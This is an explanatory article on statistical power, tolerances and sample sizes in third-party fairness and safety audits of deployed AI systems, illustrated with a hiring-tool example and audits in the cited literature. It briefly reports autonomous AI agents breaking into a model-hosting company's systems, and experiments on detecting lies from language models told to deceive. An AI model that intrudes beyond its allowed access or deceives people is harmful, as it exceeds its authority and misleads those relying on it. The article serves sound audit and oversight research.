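# Statistical power and false reassurance in third-party audits of deployed AI systems

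## What an audit tests, and why a clean result can mislead

A third-party audit of an AI system is a test by someone other than its developer or the organisation that uses it. Many audits concern deployed systems, which are those already in use, for example to screen job applicants, answer medical questions or carry out tasks on a computer. The auditor may check whether a system treats groups of people unequally, as when a hiring tool passes over older applicants, or behaves harmfully, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

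Audits often find no fault. This can mean that the system is sound, or that the audit had little chance of finding a fault. An audit with few observations will usually come out clean even when the fault is serious, so people who take its clean result as evidence of safety or fairness are falsely reassured. To interpret a clean result, a reader needs to know the audit's statistical power, which is the probability that it would detect a problem of a stated size if the problem existed.

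### Who audits, and with what access

Raji, Xu and colleagues explain in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that, by convention, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual counterparty such as a government buyer conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent outsider conducts a third-party audit. Writers disagree about what counts as a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues note that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits, although some of the best-known findings of algorithmic bias came from them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract with the developer, which excludes any auditor the developer pays. The dispute matters little for the statistics, since a sample of 50 people supports the same conclusions whoever draws it, but it matters more for what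 the auditor can sample and publish.

Some audits are required by law. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a July 2026 Illinois law that requires leading AI developers to submit their safety frameworks to annual outside audits. Developers hire their own auditors under that law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and the first audits are due from January 2028. Other audits are started by regulators, newspapers or civil society groups on their own initiative.

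The auditor's access varies just as much. Some auditors receive outcome records, which show who applied and what the system decided. Others can only submit inputs of their own choosing and read the outputs. An auditor with neither kind of access has to work from published documents and whatever the company agrees to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most third-party assessments of the leading AI companies rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that goes further. For example, after autonomous OpenAI agents recently broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in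 advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

That account comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), in which Goyal, Cen and Ho also measured how much different resources help an auditor. In one experiment, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and had an automated auditor estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Provided the auditor's own model was reasonably large, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing the classifier's internal workings cut it by only 1 to 3. This is probably because a gap between two averages is visible in the outputs, so the value of an audit for unequal treatment depends largely on how many outputs the auditor sees. For detecting lies by language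 models, access to the model's internals helped most.

### One gap, two sample sizes

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B over the long run. The auditor does not know these rates and sees only a sample, say 50 people from each group. On average the tool will select 25 from A and 20 from B, but chance typically moves each count by three or four people, enough to hide the difference or double it.

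The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the tool selects both groups at the same rate. The auditor calculates the gaps that chance alone would produce under that hypothesis, and reports a problem only if the observed gap is among the most extreme 5%. This 5% is the significance level, which the auditor fixes before looking at the data. The test is two-sided because it counts gaps in either direction. A tool with no gap will still trigger a report 5% of the time, and such a report is a false alarm, or Type I error. Failing to report a real gap is a missed problem, or Type II error. Power is the probability that the test reports a real gap of a particular size, which equals one minus the probability of missing it.

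The arithmetic is short. The standard error, which measures how much the observed gap varies from sample to sample, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 percentage points. A two-sided 5% test reports a gap only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is a little over 19 points, so in practice the two counts must differ by about ten people. The true gap is only 10 points. About 17% of samples will happen to exaggerate it enough to cross the line, and the other 83% will pass a tool that has the fault. With about 385 people in each group the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the line to 7, and the test finds the same gap 80% of the time.

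An auditor can also run the calculation in reverse to find what the existing sample could have detected. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap or failure rate that a design detects with stated power, usually 80%. With 385 people per group, it is the 10-point gap. With 50 per group, it is about 27 points, so group B's selection rate would have to fall to 23% before the audit could detect the gap reasonably reliably. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the region below this limit the "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject the hypothesis of fairness. The limit is a property of the test's design, not of the system. In an example cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), sampling more answers to each question lowered the minimum detectable effect of a language-model evaluation from 13.2% to 7.5%, with the same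 model and questions.

A confidence interval gives the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. Over many audits whose assumptions hold, 95% of the 95% intervals will contain the true gap. If the auditor of the small sample observes 25 selections in group A and 20 in group B, the interval runs from about 9 points in favour of group B to 29 points against it. The system passes the test even though the data are compatible with a very large disparity. With 385 people per group and the same observed 10-point gap, the interval runs from 3 to 17 points against group B, and the system fails.

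With a fixed sample, an auditor can miss fewer faulty tools only by flagging more fair ones. If the auditor with 50 people raises the significance level from 5% to 20%, the power to detect the 10-point gap rises from 17% to about 40%. But the auditor now flags one fair tool in five, and still misses the faulty one about 60% of the time. A false alarm may lead a company to rework or withdraw a sound system, and people who have seen several groundless warnings may stop reading them.

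### How far a pass should move a reader

Power is a probability about the test. What a reader wants is a probability about the tool, and Bayes' rule connects them:

odds of a gap after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with the gap ÷ chance of a pass without it).

This calculation assumes that a tool has either the 10-point gap or no gap. A tool without the gap passes either audit 95% of the time. A tool with the gap passes the small audit 83% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the tool has the gap by 0.83/0.95, or 0.87. A multiplier of 1 would mean the pass provided no evidence. A tool with the gap passes the large audit only 20% of the time, so a pass there multiplies the odds by 0.21.

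| Reader's belief in the gap before the audit | After a pass with 50 per group | After a pass with 385 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 80% | 78% | 46% |

The small audit should leave an undecided reader nearly undecided. The larger audit is meaningful evidence, but a reader who already had strong reasons to suspect a problem, perhaps from complaints or a similar product's record, would still put the odds of one near even.

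Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 misreadings, including the common belief that if a test has 90% power, a pass has a 10% chance of being wrong. The audit here has 80% power, but the chance that its pass is wrong, shown in the right-hand column, is 5%, 17% or 46%, depending on how likely the reader thought a problem was before the audit.

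They also report that many statisticians object to using power to interpret existing results, arguing that a confidence interval does this better. The objection is sound when the auditor publishes the numbers. For example, two audits might each have 50 people per group. One finds 22 selections in each group, and the confidence interval for the difference in selection rates extends about 19 percentage points in either direction. The other finds 25 selections in group A and 16 in group B, and its interval runs from 1 point in favour of group B to 37 points against it. Both audits pass at the 5% level, but readers should not interpret them the same way. The table is for readers who know only that an audit passed and how large its sample was, and for auditors who have not yet collected any data.

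### Three sources of false reassurance

Audits often have **too few observations**, as the 50-person audit did. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers simulated tests of whether a model that predicts students' results works equally well for two groups. The tests compared the model's AUC in each group. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. With 1,000 students in the test data, power reached 80% only for AUC differences of 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 students were too few, and test sets in higher-education research are rarely larger. When one group made up only a tenth of the students, power stayed low at that size even for a difference of 0.1.

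An audit can miss a problem by measuring the wrong quantity or testing the wrong population. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. As a result, according to Raji and colleagues, it did not discover until 2019 that such software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. More photographs would not have revealed this disparity, because nobody was measuring it.

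An audit can also sample the wrong population, in which case a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on language models that had been told to deceive. With the most data and full access to the models' internals, the detectors scored an average AUC of 0.99 on new examples of that kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who had checked such a detector only on instructed lies would trust it far too much when it flagged no lies of other kinds. The same error can occur in fairness audits. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to define the target population before calculating anything, for example the people who apply for loans in a lender's area. If the population they sample differs from the target, they should state their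 conclusions about the one they sampled.

Whether the data are adequate or openly inadequate, an audit summary can mislead if its reporting rule turns "no effect was shown" into "there is no effect". An ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it, as Halsey (2025) stresses in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Even trained researchers often forget this. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. People reading a one-page audit summary are unlikely to do better.

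A rule of this kind also rewards weak tests. A large project that repeated cancer biology experiments counted a repetition of a null result as successful if it was also nonsignificant, and 11 of 15 succeeded by that standard. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can nearly always meet such a standard by keeping the sample small. They reanalysed the 15 with an equivalence test, which assumes that an effect larger than some margin exists unless the data rule it out. Only 4 passed, even with a generous margin. A company that wants a clean audit has the same incentive to keep the sample small wherever the rules treat "no significant difference" as a pass.

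More observations fix only the first fault, a better measure or sample fixes the second, and the third requires a different rule for what counts as passing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes similar distinctions for safety tests of AI models, saying that these tests need enough data, inputs that resemble real use, and grounds for thinking that good behaviour extends beyond the prompts tested.

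### People's outcomes and a model's behaviour

An audit of outcomes measures what happened to people, so the number of people available limits its sample size. If 30 Black women applied for a job, the auditor cannot add more. An auditor with query access to a language model can usually write more test cases, if budget and permission allow, and so can look for much smaller effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tested language models for biases not stated in their reasoning, used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs per concept in its final stage. The biases it detected averaged 3.4 percentage points, far smaller than an audit of 50 people per group could reliably detect.

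Harmful behaviour is often much rarer than a selection decision. A safety audit often measures a single failure rate, whereas an audit of outcomes compares two selection rates. One dangerous answer in ten thousand may matter a great deal in a product with millions of users. When failures that rare matter, a safety test that finds none can be as uninformative as the 50-person pass.

Audits of language models can also raise false alarms because many models give different answers when asked the same question again. *Instability Floors* (2026) examines this problem in AI agents that make clinical decisions. Auditors of such agents often change only the group a patient is said to belong to and count how often the decision flips. But some decisions flip even when nothing has changed, and the rate of these flips varied eightfold between types of action. An auditor who treats every flip as bias will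 find bias in a fair system, so *Instability Floors* recommends running each unchanged case repeatedly to measure the background rate for each action.

Despite these differences, these audits use the same basic statistics. The auditor estimates a proportion from a limited number of yes-or-no results, such as whether the tool selects an applicant or whether a model's answer is harmful. How much reassurance a clean result provides depends on the size of the fault, the number of independent observations and the false-alarm rate that the auditor will accept.

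## Setting the claim, the tolerance and the sample size

Before collecting data, an auditor has to decide what the audit should be able to show. The hiring-tool test in the previous section started from the hypothesis that the tool selects both groups at the same rate, and passed the tool unless the data contradicted this. The auditor could instead start from the hypothesis that the gap between those rates is unacceptably large, and pass the tool only if the data contradict that. With plenty of data, the two tests usually give the same result. With very little data, the auditor can rarely reject either hypothesis, so the first test passes nearly every tool and the second passes few.

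### What the test presumes

Let U be the true gap, meaning the favoured group's selection rate minus the other group's, and let δ be the tolerance, the largest gap that the audit's standard accepts. A test that presumes fairness has the hypotheses

H₀: U ≤ δ and H₁: U > δ,

where H₀ is the null hypothesis and H₁ is what the auditor concludes on rejecting it. A test that presumes an excessive gap swaps them:

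H₀: U ≥ δ and H₁: U < δ.

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because rejecting the null shows that the second group is worse off by less than δ, if at all. The test sets no limit on a gap in that group's favour. An equivalence test limits the gap in both directions, with H₀: |U| ≥ δ and H₁: |U| < δ.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) observe in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that many existing methods take exact parity as the null. This presumes fairness with a tolerance of zero, so a very large audit flags gaps too small to matter. A positive tolerance solves that problem but makes small audits even weaker if the auditor still presumes fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does presume it, since its null is that the gap lies within the tolerance. In the earlier audit with 385 people per group, raising the tolerance δ from zero to 5 points would cut the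 power to detect a 10-point gap from 80% to 29%.

A draft rule for life insurers shows how a small sample can benefit a company. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, summarised by the law firm Troutman (2023), an insurer first tests whether its approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific Islander applicants differ significantly from its rate for white applicants. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap. If it is 0.05 or more, the insurer can stop. If it is lower, the insurer compares the gap with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. An insurer with data like those of the 50-person audit would stop at the first step 83% of the time, even though its true gap is twice the tolerance. *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* later excused insurers from describing such tests in their annual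 reports, on the grounds that the Division had not yet adopted testing rules.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual way to test for equivalence is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Schuirmann introduced for drug regulation in 1987. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) recommends it for its simplicity. The auditor tests one null hypothesis that the gap disadvantages group B by at least δ, and another that it favours group B by at least δ. Each test has a 5% significance level, and the system passes only if the auditor rejects both hypotheses.

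A system passes both tests when the estimated gap lies more than 1.645 standard errors inside each limit, which means the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has its full 5% in one tail. The risk of wrongly clearing a system stays at or below 5% even with two tests, because the system has to pass both. For a non-inferiority test, only the end of the interval that is worse for group B has to lie within the tolerance.

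Suppose an auditor with 385 people per group finds that the tool selected exactly half of each. The 90% interval for the gap extends 5.9 points either side of zero, so the auditor cannot clear the tool against a 5-point tolerance. With 50 people per group, the interval extends about 16 points either way, and no result could clear the tool at selection rates near 50%.

Developers can use the same reasoning to check whether a classifier still works after deployment. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a one-sided test whose null hypothesis is that the classifier's accuracy is lower on a user's data than on the original test data by more than a set margin. The classifier is approved for use on the user's data only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

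### Matching the presumption to the claim

Presuming fairness protects a sound system from false accusation. Tang and colleagues favour this approach for certifying violations, since wrongly declaring one can seriously harm a company. For early warning, where missing a violation may do more harm, they offer tests that raise alarms more readily when the gap is near the tolerance. In their example settings, the most sensitive of these tests flags a gap exactly at the tolerance, which the standard accepts, in about 13% of large audits instead of 5%. These tests still presume fairness, so a pass does not show that the gap is acceptable. Tang and colleagues leave open how to design a powerful screening test that presumes a violation instead.

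Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that in a regulatory audit the company should have to demonstrate compliance. That requirement would also reverse the company's incentive to keep the sample small, since it would benefit from supplying more data.

The main objection is that a small employer with a perfectly fair tool may never have enough applicants to pass the audit. Huang and Hooker respond with a third verdict, "insufficient information", for cases where the interval lies only partly within the tolerance. The system does not pass, but the auditor does not accuse the company of anything.

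Singh and colleagues suggest that external auditors presume fairness, because rejecting the null then shows that the model is unfair. They say internal auditors might prefer to presume unfairness, so that they can conclude that the model is fair. Presuming fairness is sound advice for a newspaper investigating a lender for discrimination, because it makes any violation the newspaper reports more credible. If the newspaper finds no violation, however, its readers learn little about whether the lender is fair.

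Many companies hire outside auditors to satisfy a law or reassure customers, and people will treat a clean result from such an audit as evidence of fairness. What the auditor presumes before testing should therefore depend on the claim in the report, regardless of who conducts the audit. An auditor who wants to report a violation should presume fairness, and one who wants to report that the system is within tolerance should presume an excessive gap. An auditor who might report either can run both tests on the same data.

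### Choosing a tolerance

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the tolerance, which it calls the margin, as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and says researchers should fix it before seeing the data. Fixing it in advance is especially important when the test assumes the gap is too large, because a company can then no longer benefit from a small sample but can still benefit from a generous tolerance.

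The choice of tolerance can decide an audit's verdict. Tang and colleagues analysed COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. Among defendants it rated high-risk, the reoffending rate was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, at 90% confidence. This establishes a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points.

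Some tolerances come from regulation. Huang and Hooker use the 5% price difference in Colorado's proposals and the four-fifths rule, which limits the ratio between two groups' rates rather than the difference. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at how unequal outcomes were before deployment, for example under a hospital's existing standard of care. An auditor who uses this baseline can tell whether the system has made outcomes more unequal, but also accepts whatever disparity already existed.

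Where no rule applies, the auditor has to justify the margin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses a margin of 0.005 in AUC, the ranking measure described earlier, to compare medical prediction models. The paper gives three reasons for this margin. It is below any plausibly meaningful difference, about a tenth of the effect that motivated the study, and similar to the random variation between training runs. The first reason is the most relevant to an audit, because the size of random variation doesn't determine how much inequality is acceptable. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) likewise recommends basing the margin on a substantive criterion, such as a service agreement, rather than choosing a round number.

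Because readers may still disagree with the tolerance, an auditor can also report the smallest tolerance the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in tests of what language models can report about their own computation. For a non-inferiority test, this is the estimated gap plus 1.645 standard errors. When the observed gap is zero and selection rates are 50%, this tolerance is about 16 points with 50 people per group and 6 points with 385. A reader who thinks the tolerance should be at most 3 points can see that neither audit is reassuring.

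An auditor needs the confidence interval as well as the estimated gap to reach a verdict. In *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026), a language model classified people's employment status from the same records under different computing configurations. With high-precision arithmetic, the gap between men and women was 5.7 points, which failed a 5-point tolerance. With a lower-precision configuration of a kind common in deployed systems, it was 4.2 points, which passed. At the decision thresholds fixed in advance, the confidence interval contained the criterion for every verdict that changed, so an auditor who checked the intervals would have treated those verdicts as unresolved. The second step of Colorado's draft is weak because it compares only the estimate with 5 points.

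### The sample-size formula

Singh and colleagues derive the number of people needed for a test that presumes fairness. The derivation starts from the standard error of the estimated gap,

SE = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people sampled from the two groups. Each σ² is a variance, which measures how much individual results vary within a group, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. The two terms add because the auditor samples the groups independently.

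The test reports a violation when the estimated gap exceeds δ + 1.96 × SE. Suppose the true gap is τ. The estimate varies around τ, and 80% of the time it exceeds τ − 0.84 × SE. For 80% power, the reporting line must therefore be no higher than that:

δ + 1.96 × SE ≤ τ − 0.84 × SE, or (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≤ τ − δ.

Let n be the total sample and p the share that comes from group 1, so that n₁ = pn and n₂ = (1 − p)n. Substituting these, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the minimum sample:

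n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)] / (τ − δ)².

The 1.96 controls false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. For 90% power, the auditor would replace 0.84 with 1.28. The bracket accounts for variation within the groups and for how the auditor divides the sample between them. The denominator is the squared distance between the true gap and the tolerance, so halving the distance quadruples the sample. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the gap was 0.3 percentage points and the formula gave a sample size of 846,671 people.

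The formula uses 1.96, the critical value for a two-sided 5% test, although the hypotheses are one-sided. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 2.5%, and an auditor willing to accept 5% could use 1.645 and sample about 21% fewer people.

Singh and colleagues advise choosing τ from prior knowledge about the model. This can lead to false reassurance if the auditor expects a large gap. For example, an auditor who expects a 20-point gap will plan for about 90 people per group and will miss a 10-point gap nearly three times in four. It is safer to set τ to the smallest gap that would be serious to miss.

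### Why error rates need more data

The variance depends on what the auditor measures. In the table, b is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are truly positive, such as patients who have a disease.

| Measure | What it is | Variance σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, s | Share of the whole group that the system selects or labels positive | s(1 − s) |
| True positive rate, t | Share of true positives that the system labels positive | t(1 − t)/b |
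| False positive rate, f | Share of true negatives that the system labels positive | f(1 − f)/(1 − b) |

To estimate error rates, the auditor has to divide the sample again, because each rate uses only part of it. If a fifth of patients have a disease, a sample of 300 contains about 60 patients who can be used to estimate how often the system detects it. The auditor also needs to know which patients actually have the disease, which isn't necessary for comparing selection rates.

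Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses US census survey data to predict whether someone has a high income. To detect the differences they found between white and Black people, an auditor would need 855 people for selection rates and 1,379 for true positive rates, about 1.6 times as many. But the gap in true positive rates was larger, at 11 points compared with 9, which made it easier to detect. If the gaps had been equal, the auditor would have needed more than twice as many people for true positive rates as for selection rates.

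### Dividing the sample between groups

The required sample is smallest when each group's share of it is proportional to that group's standard deviation, so p = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). Suppose a system catches 80% of cases in both groups, but 40% of people in the first group have the disease and only 10% in the second. The standard deviation is then twice as large in the second group, so that group should supply two thirds of the sample. This makes the total sample only 10% smaller than an equal split would.

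Sampling in proportion to the population often requires a much larger sample than the best allocation does. Black people made up 7% of the census data, and a sample with the same composition would need about 3,400 people to detect the gap in selection rates, four times as many.

An auditor working from past records often cannot choose how many people to include from each group, and adding people from the larger group raises power only up to a limit. If the hiring auditor kept the 50 people from group B but had unlimited data on group A, the power to detect the 10-point gap would rise from 17% to 30%.

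All these calculations need estimates of the variances, which can come from earlier audits or a small pilot study. Overstating a variance has the same effect as collecting too little data. For example, Huang and Hooker tested whether the prices of 34 Illinois car insurers used some factor as a stand-in for race. The standard formula overstated the variance, and the test flagged no insurer. With a corrected formula, all 34 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 16 the effect also exceeded Huang and Hooker's threshold.

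### Detecting a gap and ruling one out

For the hiring tool that selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, the variances are 0.25 and 0.24. With an equal split and a tolerance of zero, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.25/0.5 + 0.24/0.5) / 0.10² ≈ 769,

or 385 people per group.

Now suppose that a different tool selects 50% of both groups, and the auditor wants to show that group B is at most 5 points worse off. The relevant distance is now between the true gap, which is zero, and the 5-point tolerance. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, each group needs

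(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,240 people.

This is more than three times as many, mainly because the distance is half as large. A one-sided test with fairness as its null hypothesis would need almost the same number to detect a 5-point gap, so ruling out a gap does not inherently require a larger sample than finding one of the same size.

Showing that the gap is within the tolerance in both directions takes about 1,710 people per group, because a chance difference in either direction can now prevent a pass. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula accounts for only one direction and would give 1,240 here. A small but acceptable gap also increases the sample needed. If the true gap is 2 points, it is only 3 points below the tolerance, and the non-inferiority test needs about 3,400 people per group.

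The table shows how often each tool passes under a two-sided test of exact parity and under the non-inferiority test with a 5-point tolerance.

| People per group | Parity test: tool with 10-point gap passes | Parity test: tool with no gap passes | Non-inferiority test: tool with 10-point gap passes | Non-inferiority test: tool with no gap passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 95% | 2% | 13% |
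| 385 | 20% | 95% | under 1% | 40% |
| 1,240 | under 1% | 95% | under 1% | 80% |

In the smallest audit, data are so scarce that the parity test passes most faulty tools and the non-inferiority test fails to clear most fair ones. Only the parity test's error produces false reassurance. These calculations assume that the estimated gap is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for very rare harms.

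### When the data are not there

Existing records often contain far fewer people than an audit needs. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined this problem in *KAISEN*, an audit procedure for clinical risk models that they tested on simulated patients. They divided the patients by race, sex, age and 12 social characteristics such as income and insurance, and by three combinations of characteristics. This produced 78 cells, or subgroups that an audit tests separately. The median cell had 308 patients, and 54 cells had fewer than 500. The smallest cell, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

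Roy and colleagues say that detecting a 5-point gap in error rates with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group, which no cell reached. Their power table doesn't match this figure. For 8,000 patients, it lists 73% power to detect a 5-point gap, but also a minimum detectable effect of 1.6 points. A test with 80% power to detect a 1.6-point gap would have close to 100% power to detect a 5-point gap. Perhaps only one of the two columns accounts for the share of patients who have the disease.

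The formula behind the main results is more helpful. By that formula, a 5-point gap in true positive rates requires about 1,320 patients with the disease in each group. Between 17% and 38% of the simulated patients had each disease, so an auditor would need roughly 3,500 to 7,800 patients per group. The median cell is far too small by either estimate.

The audit found an average gap of 11 points between age groups, but the gap was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. By the formula, the minimum detectable effect for age is 33 points, so Roy and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the models treat age groups equally. They recommend reporting the minimum detectable effect beside every result.

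Their detectable effects are only rough guides, however. The average gap by disability was 9.5 points, below the formula's minimum detectable effect of 17 points, yet the gap was significant for all 16 diseases. This may be because the significance test pooled three simulated cohorts. Even a rough figure would improve on common practice in education research. According to Borchers, studies in that field that reported fair models typically had not considered power.

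### Power calculated after the audit

Observed power is the power a test would have if the observed gap were the true one. Hoenig and Heisey prove that it adds nothing to the p-value. An auditor may still be tempted to calculate it after a nonsignificant result, and Hoenig and Heisey list 19 journals with articles that advocated power calculations after an experiment.

The p-value and observed power both depend only on z, the observed gap divided by its standard error. In a one-sided 5% test, a result is significant if z exceeds 1.645. Observed power is the chance that a repeat of the study would be significant if the true gap equaled the observed one. When z is exactly 1.645, the p-value is 0.05 and observed power is 50%, since half of the repeats would fall above the threshold and half below. A smaller z means a higher p-value and lower observed power. A nonsignificant result in this test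 therefore always has observed power below 50%, so an auditor can never use high observed power to argue that such a result is trustworthy.

Observed power can also mislead readers about which of two passes is more convincing. The previous section compared two audits with 50 people per group. The audit with 22 selections in each group has a p-value of 1 and observed power of 5%. The audit with 25 selections in group A and 16 in group B has a p-value of about 0.06 and observed power of 46%. Anyone who thinks higher power makes a pass more convincing would trust the second audit more, although it found an 18-point gap.

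An auditor can still calculate a design's power after collecting the data, provided that the gap size assumed in the calculation does not come from the results. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that the criticisms of observed power do not apply to every power calculation made after data collection. But Hoenig and Heisey warn against using even these calculations to set limits on the true effect. In one of their examples, a test with 97% power to detect an effect of 4 finds nothing significant, yet the 95% confidence interval still includes 4.

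They also reject the rule of declaring two groups equivalent whenever the difference is nonsignificant and the test had high power to detect a gap of δ. Under this rule, collecting more data can make a fair system harder to clear. With 10,000 people per group and selection rates near 50%, any observed gap above 1.4 points is significant, so a tool with a 2-point gap would fail. An equivalence test with a 5-point tolerance would pass the same tool, because the 90% confidence interval for its gap runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points.

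## Choosing the data: past records, matched test cases and live use

The sample sizes in the previous section apply when the auditor compares independent people from two groups. Other kinds of data can require far fewer observations, but they support different conclusions. Records of real decisions show whom a system selected or rejected. Matched test cases are inputs that the auditor writes in pairs, identical except for a signal of group membership such as a name. A sample of live use contains inputs that real users recently sent and the system's outputs.

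| Data | Power | Cost and access | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of real decisions | Limited by the number of people in the smaller group | Cheap to analyse, but the company has to supply them | Outcomes for the people in the records |
| Matched test cases | High for the number of cases, if the cases are varied | Query fees and the work of writing realistic cases | The effect of the signal on the cases tested |
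| Samples of live use | Low for small groups and rare failures | Access to logs, privacy safeguards and someone to judge each output | Behaviour during the period sampled |

### Records of real decisions

Good records are hard to obtain. Singh and colleagues note that developers may refuse to share data with outside auditors, who may then have to run surveys, buy data or pay for queries. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from pymetrics, whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. Their agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research. But they knew the race of only 40% of applicants, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect demographic data.

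Past records can show gaps in real outcomes, which are often the concern of discrimination law. A gap alone does not reveal its cause, since the groups may differ in qualifications or in the jobs they apply for. Matched test cases isolate one cause but can miss others. The pymetrics models score only game play, so changing an applicant's name would change no decision, and a matched test of names would find no difference. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found that the software recommended Black and Asian applicants at substantially lower rates for some positions. Finding no difference in a test of names is therefore no evidence that a system's outcomes are equal across groups.

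### Why matching raises power

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 résumés and submits each in two versions, A and B, which differ only in the name. The system selects 50% of the A versions and 47% of the B versions:

| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A selected | 420 | 80 |
| A rejected | 50 | 450 |

In 870 pairs the system treats both versions alike, so these pairs favour neither name. McNemar's test uses only the other 130. If the name made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The auditor would expect 65 to favour A, with a standard deviation of √130/2, or 5.7. The actual number is 80, which is about 2.6 standard deviations higher. With b for the pairs that favour A and c for those that favour B, the general formula is

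z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = (80 − 50)/√130 ≈ 2.6.

This exceeds 1.96, so the auditor reports a gap. Now suppose the auditor had instead submitted 1,000 different résumés under each kind of name and obtained the same selection rates. The test for independent groups gives

z = 0.03/√(0.50 × 0.50/1000 + 0.47 × 0.53/1000) ≈ 1.3,

and the system passes. If the true rates are those in the example, the matched audit has about 75% power and the unmatched one about 27%. The unmatched audit would need about 3,800 résumés in each group to reach the same z.

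Matching helps because much of the variation in hiring decisions comes from the résumé and the job, which are the same for both versions. In the unmatched audit, one group may get stronger résumés by chance. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how strongly the two decisions vary together. Here the variance of the difference is 0.250 + 0.249 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.129, about a quarter of the variance without matching. If the two decisions in a pair were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and matching would not reduce the variance.

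To plan a matched audit, the auditor needs an estimate of d, the share of pairs in which the decisions differ. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, the number of pairs needed is roughly 7.85 × d/gap². With a 3-point gap, the audit needs about 1,130 pairs if d is 13%, and about 2,600 if the system is erratic and d is 30%. Random changes of answer fall equally on both sides of McNemar's test, so they don't cause the false alarms an auditor would get by counting every changed decision as bias. They do reduce power, and the auditor can estimate by how much from a small pilot study.

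### Matched applications to employers

Researchers used this method on human recruiters long before they tested language models. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and count the replies. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large US firms. They aimed for 125 vacancies per firm, each in a different county, with four pairs of applications per vacancy. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The rest of each application varied at random, so the pairs were less closely matched than two versions of one résumé would be.

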